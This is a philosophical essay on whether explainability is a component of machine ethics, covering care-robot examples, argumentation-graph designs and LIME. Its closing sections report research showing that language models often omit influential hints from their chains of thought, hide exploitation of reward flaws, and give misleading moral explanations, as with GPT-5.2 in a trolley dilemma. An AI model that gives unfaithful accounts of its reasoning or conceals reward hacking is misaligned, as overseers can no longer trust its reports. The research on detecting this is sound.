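Suppose a care robot lets poor patients die to free their beds for rich ones, and says so clearly and accurately to anyone who asks. The robot is wicked even though it is perfectly explainable. One might conclude that explainability has nothing to do with being ethical and merely gives people information they can use well or badly.

An explainable machine can still act unethically, but this shows only that explainability isn't enough to make a machine ethical. Explainability could still be a component of machine ethics, just as honesty can be part of good conduct even though a burglar may be honest.

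The example is more troubling for the component view because the robot's frankness may not make it any better morally. Frankness helps the hospital to stop the robot, but that only shows that it is useful as a tool. If nobody could stop the robot, telling the patients what it was doing might only make things worse for them. A defender of the component view can reply with Moore's point that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Explaining a refusal of treatment may add a good deal of value when a patient is otherwise treated decently and none when he is treated abominably. Similarly, many people regard courage as part of good character even though it makes a villain more dangerous. This case alone therefore can't settle the dispute.

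Cave and colleagues worry about a different wicked machine, one that uses convincing but deceptive explanations to persuade people to accept serious departures from ethical behaviour. Such a machine is not explainable in the relevant sense, because its statements do not let anyone understand why it acted. It is still dangerous in practice, since listeners may be unable to tell an accurate explanation from a merely persuasive one.

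Speith grants that people will accept a machine less readily if an accurate explanation reveals moral principles they condemn. He doesn't count this as a disadvantage, because explanations should ideally lead to justified acceptance. By that standard, the frank robot's explanation works as it should.

### Giving up explanations for accuracy

Robbins says it is widely acknowledged that explainability and power conflict in AI, so developers have to trade one for the other. This suggests another argument for the tool view. If an opaque program diagnoses cancer more accurately than any program that can explain itself, insisting on explanations will lead to more deaths. Most people would choose accuracy, and if they would give up explainability for better results, it seems that explainability can only be a tool.

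But people also give up one part of morality for another. When the healthcare robot lets a patient refuse his medicine, it gives up some benefit to his health for the sake of his autonomy, yet nobody infers from this that health matters only as a means to autonomy.

If accuracy and explainability really do conflict, that may count against the view that explainability is only a tool. Suppose one program diagnoses 95 cases out of 100 correctly but cannot explain its diagnoses, while another gets 92 right and can. Assume that these figures already account for every mistake doctors caught by reading the explanations. If explanations matter only because they lead to correct diagnoses, a hospital that chooses the more accurate program loses nothing. Anyone who thinks the hospital does lose something must think that explanations matter for another reason. They might have some other useful effect,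 such as making it easier to tell who was at fault, or the hospital might owe them to its patients whatever their effects.

The size of the conflict is also uncertain. Besides the emergency-call program, Robbins mentions one that classifies moles as malignant or harmless more accurately than dermatologists do. Both examples compare an opaque program with people, not with an explainable program for the same task, so they show the loss from banning opaque programs only if the alternative is to use no program. Explanations can also improve accuracy. Speith notes that they help developers find and correct defects in a machine's moral capacities.

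The mole program performed poorly on patients with dark skin. Robbins argues that explanations would not have fixed this, because the program did not base its outputs on skin colour. The way to discover the problem is to test the program separately on those patients.

### Trusting what works

The philosopher Alex John London made the case for tested accuracy in 2019, using medicine as his model. As Buijsman reports, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that they have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. Other treatments that should have worked in theory turned out to harm patients. Randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results, are a better guide than such theories. London concludes that people should judge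 an algorithm the same way, by how well it performs rather than how well they understand it.

Buijsman replies that London should compare algorithms with the doctor who prescribes aspirin. She makes the decision, and she can explain it by saying that aspirin has worked for patients with similar symptoms and that trials confirm this. An algorithm that recommends a treatment takes over part of her job, so the right comparison is with her reasons rather than the chemistry of the pill. London's cases of harmful treatments even suggest that reasons are worth knowing, because the doctors in them went wrong by relying on theory when they should have looked at the evidence.

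This reply is partly right, but London has an answer. If "it worked in trials" is an acceptable reason for prescribing aspirin, a doctor could give the same reason for following an algorithm. That would explain her decision but not the algorithm's output. Robbins, who otherwise sympathizes with opaque programs, shows why this is unsatisfactory with an example. A nurse asks why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, and somebody tells her that it must have been right because the surgeon is the best in the world. The surgeon's good record is a reason to let the surgeon operate, but it does not explain why the sponge was left in the patient.

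Buijsman admits that people may trust their doctors mainly because of their track record. He also discusses Durán and Jongsma, who defend a more general version of this idea using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say why. On this view, a patient can be justified in believing an opaque program's diagnosis. Buijsman does not try to refute the theory, and it is a strong one for diagnoses because a biopsy can eventually show whether the program was right.

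However, a system's reliability can only be judged against what it is supposed to achieve. People can agree on this for the cancer program described by Cave and colleagues, but they disagree about which patients the other system, which manages a whole hospital, should put first. Suppose one policy gives scarce beds to the patients who stand to gain the most years of life, and another gives them to the sickest. After a year, the first policy may have saved more years of life, and the second more of the patients who were closest to death. The hospital could measure both results exactly, but no test could establish which policy was better in the way a biopsy can check the cancer program's results.

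Some philosophers think there isn't even a hidden right answer. Cave and colleagues explain that value monists believe all possible actions can be placed in a single ranking from best to worst, whereas pluralists think some values cannot be measured against each other, so certain dilemmas have no solution. If the pluralists are right about hospital beds, no amount of testing could reveal the correct allocation. Even monists, if they disagree about the ranking, have no results they could all accept as a test.

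A defender of tested accuracy might suggest that the public settle the priorities first, so that inspectors could then test how reliably the system followed the chosen policy. Cave and colleagues observe that societies do reach compromises on contested questions through votes, courts and public consultation. Testing would be enough if the policy covered every case in full detail. Where ethicists cannot state a complete rule, inspectors would still have to look at how the system had weighed the considerations in particular cases. Cave and colleagues think people may well demand better explanations from such systems than they expect from each other.

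The disagreement also applies to the cancer clinic. The program in the example does better on every count, but if it reduced the harm from untreated tumours while subjecting more healthy people to unnecessary treatment, somebody would have to decide how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable to find one more tumour. Trial data can inform that decision but cannot settle it. The clinic could deal with this by publishing the balance it had chosen, without explaining the program's recommendation to any individual patient.

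The hospital case is therefore a good reply to London, but it shows only that explanation is necessary there, not that it is a component of machine ethics. To show that it is a component, one has to say why a patient last in the queue should hear the reasons even if those reasons are beyond criticism.

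## Giving reasons as part of moral agency

People who treat each other morally routinely explain their actions, listen to complaints and sometimes apologize. This is one reason to tell the patient who is last in the queue why she is there. A machine that ranks patients faultlessly but cannot explain the ranking does only part of what a person in that job would do.

Cave and colleagues supply most of the material for this argument. They expect many people to hesitate before letting a machine replace a human decision-maker if it cannot explain and justify its decisions, even if every decision meets human standards. Cave and colleagues offer this as a motive for research, but a defender of the component view can combine it with their picture of morality as a social system to build an argument:

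1. Morality is partly a social practice in which people give and ask for reasons, challenge one another and make amends.
2. A machine that cannot give its reasons cannot take a full part in this practice.
3. Machine ethics aims to build machines that can take a full part in it.
4. Therefore, the ability to give reasons is part of what machine ethics aims to build.

Giving reasons is part of the practice, whereas the loudspeaker or screen a robot needs to give them is only a tool. The argument therefore shows more than that machine ethics needs explanation. Unlike Speith's argument from responsibility and human agency, it does not also make event logs and clean cameras components of machine ethics. This makes it the strongest argument for the component view, though all three premises need some qualification.

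### What the practice is for

Psychologists also describe morality as a practice. Voiklis and Malle write that human societies have developed a network of rules, norms and values, and practices for enforcing them, such as blame, praise, apology and reconciliation. They call both the network and the practices "tools". A tool of society can still be part of morality, but if the practices serve only to regulate behaviour, machines need them much less than people do. Nobody can correct a careless nurse's priorities overnight, so her colleagues have to criticize her and hope that she listens. But Moor points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that people could simply repair or reprogram a robot that is not a full ethical agent.

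The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends including robots in the practice of blame on practical grounds. Military robots that have to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should build them to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. People could then correct the robots in the field by blaming them. If a software update corrected them faster, there would be no reason left to blame them.

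The argument therefore works only if giving reasons matters for more than its effect on future behaviour. This is plausible among people. A patient's family can reasonably ask a surgeon why he skipped a routine check, even if he has since retired and will never operate again. Whether the same holds for a machine's decisions depends partly on what people owe to those they have harmed.

### Moral communication as an element of competence

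In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Malle and Scheutz ask which capacities make human beings morally competent and how engineers could give them to a robot. They list four: a system of norms with the language to discuss it, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. Their later paper, *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), makes moral vocabulary a separate element and arranges the resulting five from prerequisites to the capacities that build on them. Malle and Scheutz argue that without communication, the other capacities cannot achieve morality's most important social function, people regulating each other's behaviour.

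Communication includes explaining one's own conduct as well as criticizing others, and people expect different explanations for deliberate and accidental acts. Suppose a care robot deliberately withholds a sedative and later knocks over a drip stand by accident. It would have to justify withholding the sedative by giving a reason. To excuse the accident, it would have to give a cause, such as a wet floor, and people would also want to know what the robot could and should have done to prevent it. Malle and Scheutz's *Learning How to Behave* also lists apologizing and declaring an intention to do better among the possible purposes of such explanations.

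This supports the component view, but less strongly than the word "competence" suggests. Malle and Scheutz's framework lists what ordinary people expect of one another, and they say it does not determine what true moral competence is. People may expect things of a robot that have no bearing on whether it is ethical. Malle and Scheutz also allow for partial competence, so a machine could judge and decide without being able to communicate. They suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and at least one of the other four elements, which need not be communication. On this account, a robot that cannot communicate has some moral competence, but it is incomplete. That is enough for the component view, provided ordinary expectations are a good guide to what moral competence includes.

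Moor's description of full ethical agents does not require an agent to be able to justify every judgement it makes, although the usual summaries of his classification say that a full ethical agent can justify its judgements. Moor writes that full ethical agents, like explicit ones, make ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations, and adds in brackets that "in many cases" they can provide "some justification". He does not treat justification as what sets full agents apart, so explicit agents seem able to provide it too.

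Moor also treats justification as a tool for detecting competence when he discusses how to evaluate explicit agents. An examiner could compare a robot's decisions with those of people, or ask the robot to justify them. Moor prefers to ask, because people often disagree about ethics, which leaves no agreed answers for comparison. If the robot's justifications are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, this is evidence that it is competent in that area. A mathematics teacher asks pupils to show their working for a similar reason, but a pupil who does the sum in her head may understand it just as well.

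### Who has to take part

Machines may be unable to take part in some of the practice, such as apologizing, even if they can explain themselves. Cave and colleagues note that a machine cannot feel remorse, so its apology may not be genuine. They reply that states and corporations apologize too, presumably without feeling anything. But a corporation, unlike a machine, owns property it can offer as compensation and consists of people who can feel remorse on its behalf. Cave and colleagues therefore suggest a social or legal framework in which the machine, its owners or its designers could apologize.

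This suggestion helps machines fit into morality, but it also weakens the argument for building machines that explain themselves. If the owners can apologize for a robot, they can presumably explain its decisions too. Suppose a robot wrongly moves a patient down the queue, and the hospital's director tells her why, admits the priorities were wrong and pays for her treatment elsewhere. She has received a reason, an apology and compensation without the robot explaining anything. Parents do the same when their toddler breaks a neighbour's window.

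The director can explain the decision only if somebody can find out how the robot made it. The practice therefore requires the robot to be explainable, at least to engineers who analyse it from outside, but does not clearly require it to explain itself. This fits Speith's broad notion of explainability better than the idea that a moral machine must be able to explain its own decisions.

It is also doubtful that machine ethics should always aim for participation. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) compare robots in care homes with therapy dogs. A dog needs training to be safe around residents, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Nor does a heart monitor in intensive care need to reflect on its conduct, even though lives depend on it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that engineers should build safe robots and stop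 calling them moral, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that nobody disputes the need for safe machines, and that the question is whether some machines should be more than safe.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish putting a machine in a morally charged situation from giving it a moral role, which suggests an answer. The heart monitor has no moral role, and if it raises a false alarm, a technician's report is enough. A robot that decides whether to accept a patient's refusal of medicine is making a decision that a nurse would have had to give reasons for. The premise that machine ethics aims at participation is plausible for this kind of machine but not for the monitor. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather leave such decisions to people, who could then also give the reasons.

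### Acting for reasons without stating them

Suppose a hospital does give a robot such a role, and the robot decides well for good reasons but cannot state them. People are sometimes in a similar position, and philosophers and psychologists have studied some of these cases closely.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says the man is white, and afterwards reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he acts for a good moral reason, even though he does not recognize it as one. He cannot give Jim up because he has come to see him as a fellow human being on their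 journey.

A robot could be in Huck's position. Suppose a care robot has learned from examples to stay with patients in distress. One night it stays at a bedside past the end of its round, and its self-monitoring program, which contains only the timetable, reports a fault. The report is wrong, because the robot stayed in response to the patient's distress, but this error doesn't make the robot's behaviour any worse.

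Some philosophers think that an act earns moral credit only if the agent does it because it is right, and they may say that Huck was merely lucky in his sympathies. But even if Arpaly is right that Huck deserves credit, he cannot explain to the two men, or to himself, what is wrong with returning Jim, so he cannot defend what he has done or change anybody's mind about slavery. This limits what he can contribute to morality as a social practice, though it does not make his protecting Jim any worse.

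Moral dumbfounding is harder to interpret. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong and mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students stuck to their verdict but admitted they could not explain it. Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards, mainly to persuade others.

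Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many participants do not believe that nobody in the story comes to harm, so they have a reason for their verdict, which the interviewer wrongly dismisses. Cillian McHugh and colleagues repeated the interviews in a 2017 paper and again found people who admitted that they had no reason, or who just restated that the act was wrong. The rate of dumbfounding depends on which of these responses one counts.

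Dumbfounding is weak evidence that people can have good reasons they are unable to state. If Haidt is right, the students had an intuition but no good reason, whereas if Royzman is right, they had a reason and stated it. The experiment would support this only if the students were responding to a real danger that they could not put into words, and the interviews do not establish that. The interviews do show that normal adults can lack a justification for a firm moral judgement, so moral agency can't require always having one ready. The students also seem to have felt that they ought to have one, since they kept looking for reasons after the interviewer had rejected several.

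Small children are a different case, because people do not yet treat them as full moral agents. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998), young children can perform actions, as animals can, but this does not automatically make them moral agents. Yet Voiklis and Malle report that even the youngest members of a community help to enforce its norms. Malle and Scheutz add that young children can detect many violations but still find it hard to apply the norms to their own plans. A silent robot would do the opposite, following norms reliably but never commenting on anyone's conduct, including its own.

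A three-year-old who gives her blanket to a crying friend is being kind even if she cannot explain why she did it. Adults still ask her the reasons for what she does, especially when she has hit someone, and over the years she learns to answer. They treat giving reasons as part of growing up, which suggests that it is part of mature moral competence, even though children can be kind before they learn to do it.

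Huck, the students and the child all fail to state a particular reason, but each of them can state others or will learn to. Huck can explain many of his other decisions, and the students could no doubt have said why it is wrong to steal a bicycle. These cases show that someone can act for a good reason without being able to state it, but not that someone who could never state any reason would be a complete moral agent.

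The silent care robot is the only one of these cases in which the inability is total. Much of its silence has a parallel in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that people's moral thinking is often not explicit, and that a cook may be unable to work out how to make an omelette from the available ingredients without starting to cook. An experienced nurse may similarly know when to stop pressing a patient to take his medicine but be unable to say much about how she knows. If the patient's daughter asks, though, the nurse can usually give some reason, such as that he was frightened and needed an hour. If she could never give such reasons, her colleagues would probably trust her practical skill but still not let her decide alone. They might be reluctant only because they worried about mistakes they could not foresee, in which case they would have no reason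 to be reluctant about a silent robot that never made any.

### Whether machines act for reasons at all

Comparing a robot with Huck assumes that a robot can act for a reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny this in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which argues against autonomous weapons. They first argue that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, so a robot cannot reproduce it. They then argue that even if a robot's decisions were as good as people's or better, it would not make them for the right reasons. They compare such a weapon with a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He shoots only legitimate targets, but there is still something wrong with sending him to fight. The weapon does not share his hatred, but like him it does not act for good reasons.

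If this is right, a robot that appears to state its reasons has none of its own. The programmers could give their reasons, and engineers could describe what caused the robot's behaviour, but the robot could not take part in giving reasons. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that the weaker ethical agents in Moor's classification are not agents at all.

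A machine can act for moral reasons in a weaker sense. Formosa and Ryan note that a cash machine acts in ways consistent with honesty but not from considerations of honesty. They contrast it with a car that, in an unavoidable crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because its program treats maximizing happiness as right. The car's ethics may be crude, but a moral consideration is part of the process that steers it. Someone can therefore ask what that consideration was, whether or not the car experiences caring about it. Such a car could also be built with no means of answering, so machines too can act for reasons without being able to state them.

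Another reply is that machine ethics does not need moral agents. Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a blog post, distinguishes good people from good acts. A good person needs good motives, but an act can be good even if the agent had no particular desire to do good. Current robots deserve neither praise nor blame, but they can still do good or bad things. Moor makes a similar point with chess programs, which play well without consciousness because they receive the right information and process it properly. This is convincing for a care robot, because a patient who needs a doctor is just as well off if the robot that fetches one has no motives.

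Anyone who gives this reply, as Speith does, cannot base the component view on moral agency. A defender of that view does better to rely on moral competence, which Malle and Scheutz deliberately separate from moral agency and its disputes about consciousness and free will. They argue that ordinary people require much less than metaphysical freedom. A robot that uses what it has learned about the world to guide its actions towards its goals displays choice in the everyday sense. People also ask hospitals and governments for their reasons without supposing that these institutions have experiences. On this approach, a machine can take part in the practice of giving reasons if people can question its reasons and its answers affect what happens next. Purves and colleagues could still object that the machine is only imitating this practice.

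### Machine ethics as the tool

Cave and colleagues also discuss explanation as a possible benefit of giving machines the ability to reason ethically. To explain its ethical reasons, a machine has to represent moral reasoning and communicate it in a form that people understand. Ethical reasoning, and so machine ethics in the narrow sense, is then a tool for explanation rather than the reverse.

In some examples, the machine does nothing except explain. Susan Leigh Anderson hopes that programming ethical theories into machines will force philosophers to face what those theories imply. Such a machine would have to show how it reached each conclusion, since the conclusion alone would teach a philosopher very little. Similarly, a personal adviser might point out to a diner that ordering a steak conflicts with her commitment to limiting climate change, and its ethical reasoning would be useless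 to her without that explanation.

A machine does not always need ethical reasoning to give an ethical explanation. A cash machine could display a notice saying that it limits withdrawals to protect customers from thieves. This would be a good ethical reason, but it would be the bank's, supplied by its staff. When a machine applies one fixed rule, the people who chose the rule can explain it. Machine ethics becomes a tool for explanation in cases like the healthcare robot's, where no person has decided in advance how to balance health against autonomy. Only the robot has weighed the two in this patient's case, so an explanation has to draw on its reasoning.

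This reversal is compatible with the component view, because "machine ethics" means different things in the two claims. Explanation can be part of what the broad project aims at, while the narrow project is a means of achieving explanation. This works only if the reasoning a machine reports is at least partly the reasoning that produced its decision. Otherwise, its explanations are what Cave and colleagues call "just-so" stories, which a machine could produce without any capacity for ethical reasoning.

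## Real reasons and reasons supplied afterwards

Suppose two care robots leave a dying patient and tell the family that the battery was too low to help. One robot decided to leave by weighing its charge against the patient's needs. The other used a neural network that nobody understands, and a separate program then looked for a respectable reason that fitted the situation. Engineers could delete that program, and the second robot would keep making the same decisions for the same unknown reasons.

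The claim that explanation is a component of machine ethics is much more plausible for the robot that weighed its charge. If giving reasons is part of morality as a social practice, a robot takes part in that practice only by giving the reasons it acted on. The family might ask whether the robot would have stayed if its battery had been full. The separate program's explanation implies that it would have, but nothing connects this with what the network would have done.

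A machine's explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that really produced the decision, but it can come after the decision. People usually explain their actions afterwards, and a surgeon can give a family an honest answer a week after the operation. Whether the explanation is faithful depends largely on how the machine produces it.

### Deciding by argument

One way to get faithful explanations is to build a machine that decides by weighing reasons and keeps a record of them. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* proposes such a design for the hospital robot with three patients. For each decision, the robot builds an "argumentation graph", a network of arguments for its options. It then takes the option with the most support and stores the graph so that people can consult it later. Baum, Hermanns and Speith call the explanation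 a "byproduct" of the decision.

A robot that knew all the relevant facts would not need the graph. It could use its moral principles to rule out some options and then choose the remaining one that best served its task. But this robot is not told how urgent a request is, because patients might then be tempted to call everything urgent. It therefore cannot tell which principles apply, since that depends on facts such as whether a patient needs resuscitating. It deals with this uncertainty in three steps.

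1. **Case distinction.** The robot lists every state of the world that is compatible with what it knows. For each state, it finds the principles that would apply and constructs an argument from each: if this is the situation, then this principle permits only these options.
2. **Reason aggregation.** For each option, the robot collects the arguments that permit it. Each argument supplies a "pro tanto" reason, which counts in favour of the option but which other reasons can outweigh. The strength of the reason is the probability of the situation multiplied by the relevance of the principle, a number that is higher for principles that rank higher. The robot adds up these strengths.
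3. **Final action.** The robot adds the option's expected utility, which measures how well it serves the robot's ordinary goals, and performs the option with the highest total. If there is a tie, it picks at random.

The total for an option is therefore:

total = sum of (probability of situation × relevance of principle) + expected utility

In an example with invented numbers, the robot can either answer a patient's call or recharge, because it doesn't have enough power to answer and then reach the charging station. From past requests, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that the patient needs resuscitating and an 80 per cent chance that he wants a glass of water. Its designers have given it two principles. The principle of saving life, with a relevance of 10, is to answer if a patient needs resuscitating. The principle of saving power, with a relevance of 2, is to recharge if a request is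 minor and answering would leave the robot stranded.

| Possible situation | Principle that applies | Option it permits | Strength of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs resuscitating | Saving life | Answer | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Patient wants water | Saving power | Recharge | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |

Suppose the expected utility is 0.5 for answering and 0.7 for recharging, which is higher because a stranded robot cannot work. The totals are 2.5 for answering and 2.3 for recharging, so the robot answers the call.

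Anyone can now read the explanation from the graph. The robot answered because there was a one-in-five chance that the patient needed resuscitating, and because saving a life matters much more than saving power. The patient probably wanted only water, which favoured recharging, but not enough to outweigh the risk of an emergency. The graph also shows that, with the other numbers unchanged, the robot would have gone to recharge if the chance of an emergency had been below about 18 per cent.

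This explanation is faithful because the robot used these numbers to decide. If an engineer deleted the argument about resuscitation, the total for answering would fall to 0.5 and the robot would recharge. Baum, Hermanns and Speith add that a person who knows the principles and probabilities can work out the result independently of the robot. They call such explanations "rationalizations", a term they take from the philosopher Donald Davidson, for whom a rationalization gives the agent's reason for acting. In everyday speech the word means almost the opposite, a respectable reason that somebody invents afterwards.

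### What the graph leaves unexplained

The graph starts from a description of the situation but does not show where that description came from. Suppose the robot's camera software mistakes a sleeping patient for an unconscious one. The graph will accurately record that the robot rated an emergency as likely, but not why. It also does not show where the probabilities came from, which the authors assume the robot can derive from past statistics. The expected utilities may also come from a machine learning program that nobody can inspect.

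The weights are more troubling because they are part of the moral reasoning. If saving life had a relevance of 8 instead of 10, the total for answering would be 2.1 and the robot would recharge. Both numbers are consistent with the ranking, which only places saving life above saving power. The patient's family can see from the graph that the robot used 10, but the graph doesn't show why 10 was the right number, and only the designers could try to justify it.

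The designers also have to choose how the robot combines the numbers. In an example from the same framework, one option has a moral strength of 18 and an expected utility of 3, while another scores 10 on both. Addition favours the first option by 21 to 20, but multiplication favours the second by 100 to 54. The authors choose addition because they think of reasons as forces, which physicists add together, though they say they have not finally settled the question. The analogy seems a weak basis for a moral decision that depends on which method is used.

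Other designs learn their weighting from examples. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) recommends writing a machine's ethics as logical rules because people can read them. Under such a rule, a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold and the machine can safely assume that certain others do not. The paper describes two earlier systems, MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. Each duty has a weight, and the right action is the one with the largest weighted sum. The systems learn rules from examples for when one action takes precedence over another, and people can inspect and correct these rules.

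Engineers can trace a weighting back to judgements about particular cases. This leaves open why those judgements were right, but an explanation can be faithful and worth having without being complete. Human explanations also stop somewhere. A nurse who spent an hour with a frightened patient might be unable to say why his fear mattered exactly as much as it did.

The graph does not rule out bad behaviour. Baum and his co-authors think designers should stop a robot from abandoning a dying patient to recharge, but they admit that their method cannot guarantee this under uncertainty. In their example, a robot that estimated the chance of an emergency at 15 per cent would leave, and the patient might die. They conclude that the robot's behaviour is always justifiable, though perhaps not verifiably ethical. Designers could give saving life priority over everything else, but the robot would then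 answer every call that had the slightest chance of being an emergency, and its battery would soon run out.

The graph also has to be turned into an explanation that a person can use. The example has one unknown fact with two possible values. Twenty such facts would give the robot more than a million situations to consider, and nobody could read the resulting graph. Someone would have to select the arguments worth mentioning, and a bad selection could mislead a listener even if every argument in it was genuine. The paper leaves open how to extract useful explanations, so even this design does not guarantee that the family hears a faithful one.

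### Fitting an explanation afterwards

After a network has made a decision, engineers can try to explain it without looking inside the network. A well-known method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the network on each and records the results. It then looks for a simple model that gives similar results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The copies closest to the original case count most in this search. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. As Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the method chooses the simple model by how well it predicts the network's behaviour near the case.

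The simple model can match the network fairly well and still be misleading. Suppose a network makes a care robot stay at a bedside only if the patient's oxygen is low and no doctor is nearby. If the four combinations of these two facts count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum adds 0.5 for low oxygen and 0.5 for the absence of a doctor, then subtracts 0.25. The result is 0.75 when both facts hold, 0.25 when only one does and -0.25 when neither does, so it is highest in the one case where the robot stays.

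Low oxygen makes no difference to the robot's decision when a doctor is nearby, but a nurse who reads these weights would naturally conclude that it always gives the robot some reason to stay. A more complicated model could include the combination of these two facts, but a network may respond to thousands of combinations, and a model that included them all would be as hard to understand as the network.

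The network's response to the altered copies may also reveal little about how it treats real patients if the copies do not resemble them. Mayne and colleagues tested a different method of altering cases on the records of breast cancer patients and found that it produced medically inconsistent cases. Using real records avoids this problem, but if the sickest patients always have the rooms nearest the charging station, an analysis may suggest that the robot gives priority to the sick when it is only favoring short trips.

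Such explanations can still be useful. LIME at least tests the actual network, unlike a program that simply looks for a respectable reason. Baum, Hermanns and Speith suggest that somebody could reconstruct an argumentation graph for an opaque robot in hindsight. They recognize that the graph might not reflect the robot's true reasons, so they propose deriving predictions from it and trying to prove them wrong. A reconstruction that survived many such tests would be useful for predicting what the robot will do next. It still would not show that the robot had weighed any reasons, since different processes can produce the same behaviour.

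### A language model's own account

Language models can give fluent reasons for their answers, and many write out a passage of reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before answering. If the answer depends on this passage, the passage resembles the argumentation graph, because the explanation helps produce the decision. But the passage is closer to a rationalization if the model would have given the same answer without it.

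In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this by planting hints. A hint might be a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If the model gives that answer only when the hint is present, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently based their answers on the hint but left it out of their chains of thought.

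*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. It again found that models often did not mention the hints. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the rate of disclosure at well under 20 per cent, although it varied with the model and the hint. Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward also tended not to mention doing so. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading chains of thought can reveal some bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

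Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and hints may be an especially unfavourable test of whether a chain of thought is faithful, because a model can copy a suggested answer without any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites contrary evidence that models often continue writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

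In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested more directly whether the written reasoning matters. They inserted mistakes into chains of thought, or paraphrased them, to see whether the answers changed. If a mistake has no effect, the answer probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that models differed widely in how much they relied on their reasoning, and that larger models seemed to rely on it less. It also describes later work that found that difficulty and training mattered more than size. Models relied more on their written reasoning when problems required more computation and when companies had trained them specifically to reason.

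Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model picks the television series *Phineas and Ferb* from a list, and its chain of thought says that the series was a big hit. The model chose the series in all 30 attempts when it came first in the list, but in only 4 when the researchers moved it to the end. The show's fame may have had some influence, but its position mattered much more, and the chain of thought did not mention position. A model that chose patients for treatment in this way would be giving a respectable reason for a decision it had made largely on the order of the names.

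### Moral choices and the reasons for them

Mayne and colleagues give a more favourable account of language models' explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiment, a second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to predict how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It makes one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

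gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25 per cent. A gain of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and used five other models to make the predictions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 11 to 37 per cent. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks, which is evidence against the view that their explanations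 are only plausible stories.

Still, an explanation can be predictive without being faithful. Suppose a robot says it goes to room one first because the patient there is the sickest, but it actually goes there because the room is nearest. An observer who believes the explanation will correctly predict most of the robot's visits, as long as the sickest patients stay in that room. Someone who wants the robot's reasons should not be satisfied with this explanation, though it may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the robot will do.

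Between 5 and 15 per cent of the models' explanations were also highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide for a vehicle that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

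Many people would accept the principle that GPT-5.2 cited as a justification, but it doesn't seem to have been the model's reason. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the facts that are most important to the task. They do not think models generally use explanations to hide prejudice. When a model predicted people's incomes, for example, changes in a person's education made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex or race did not.

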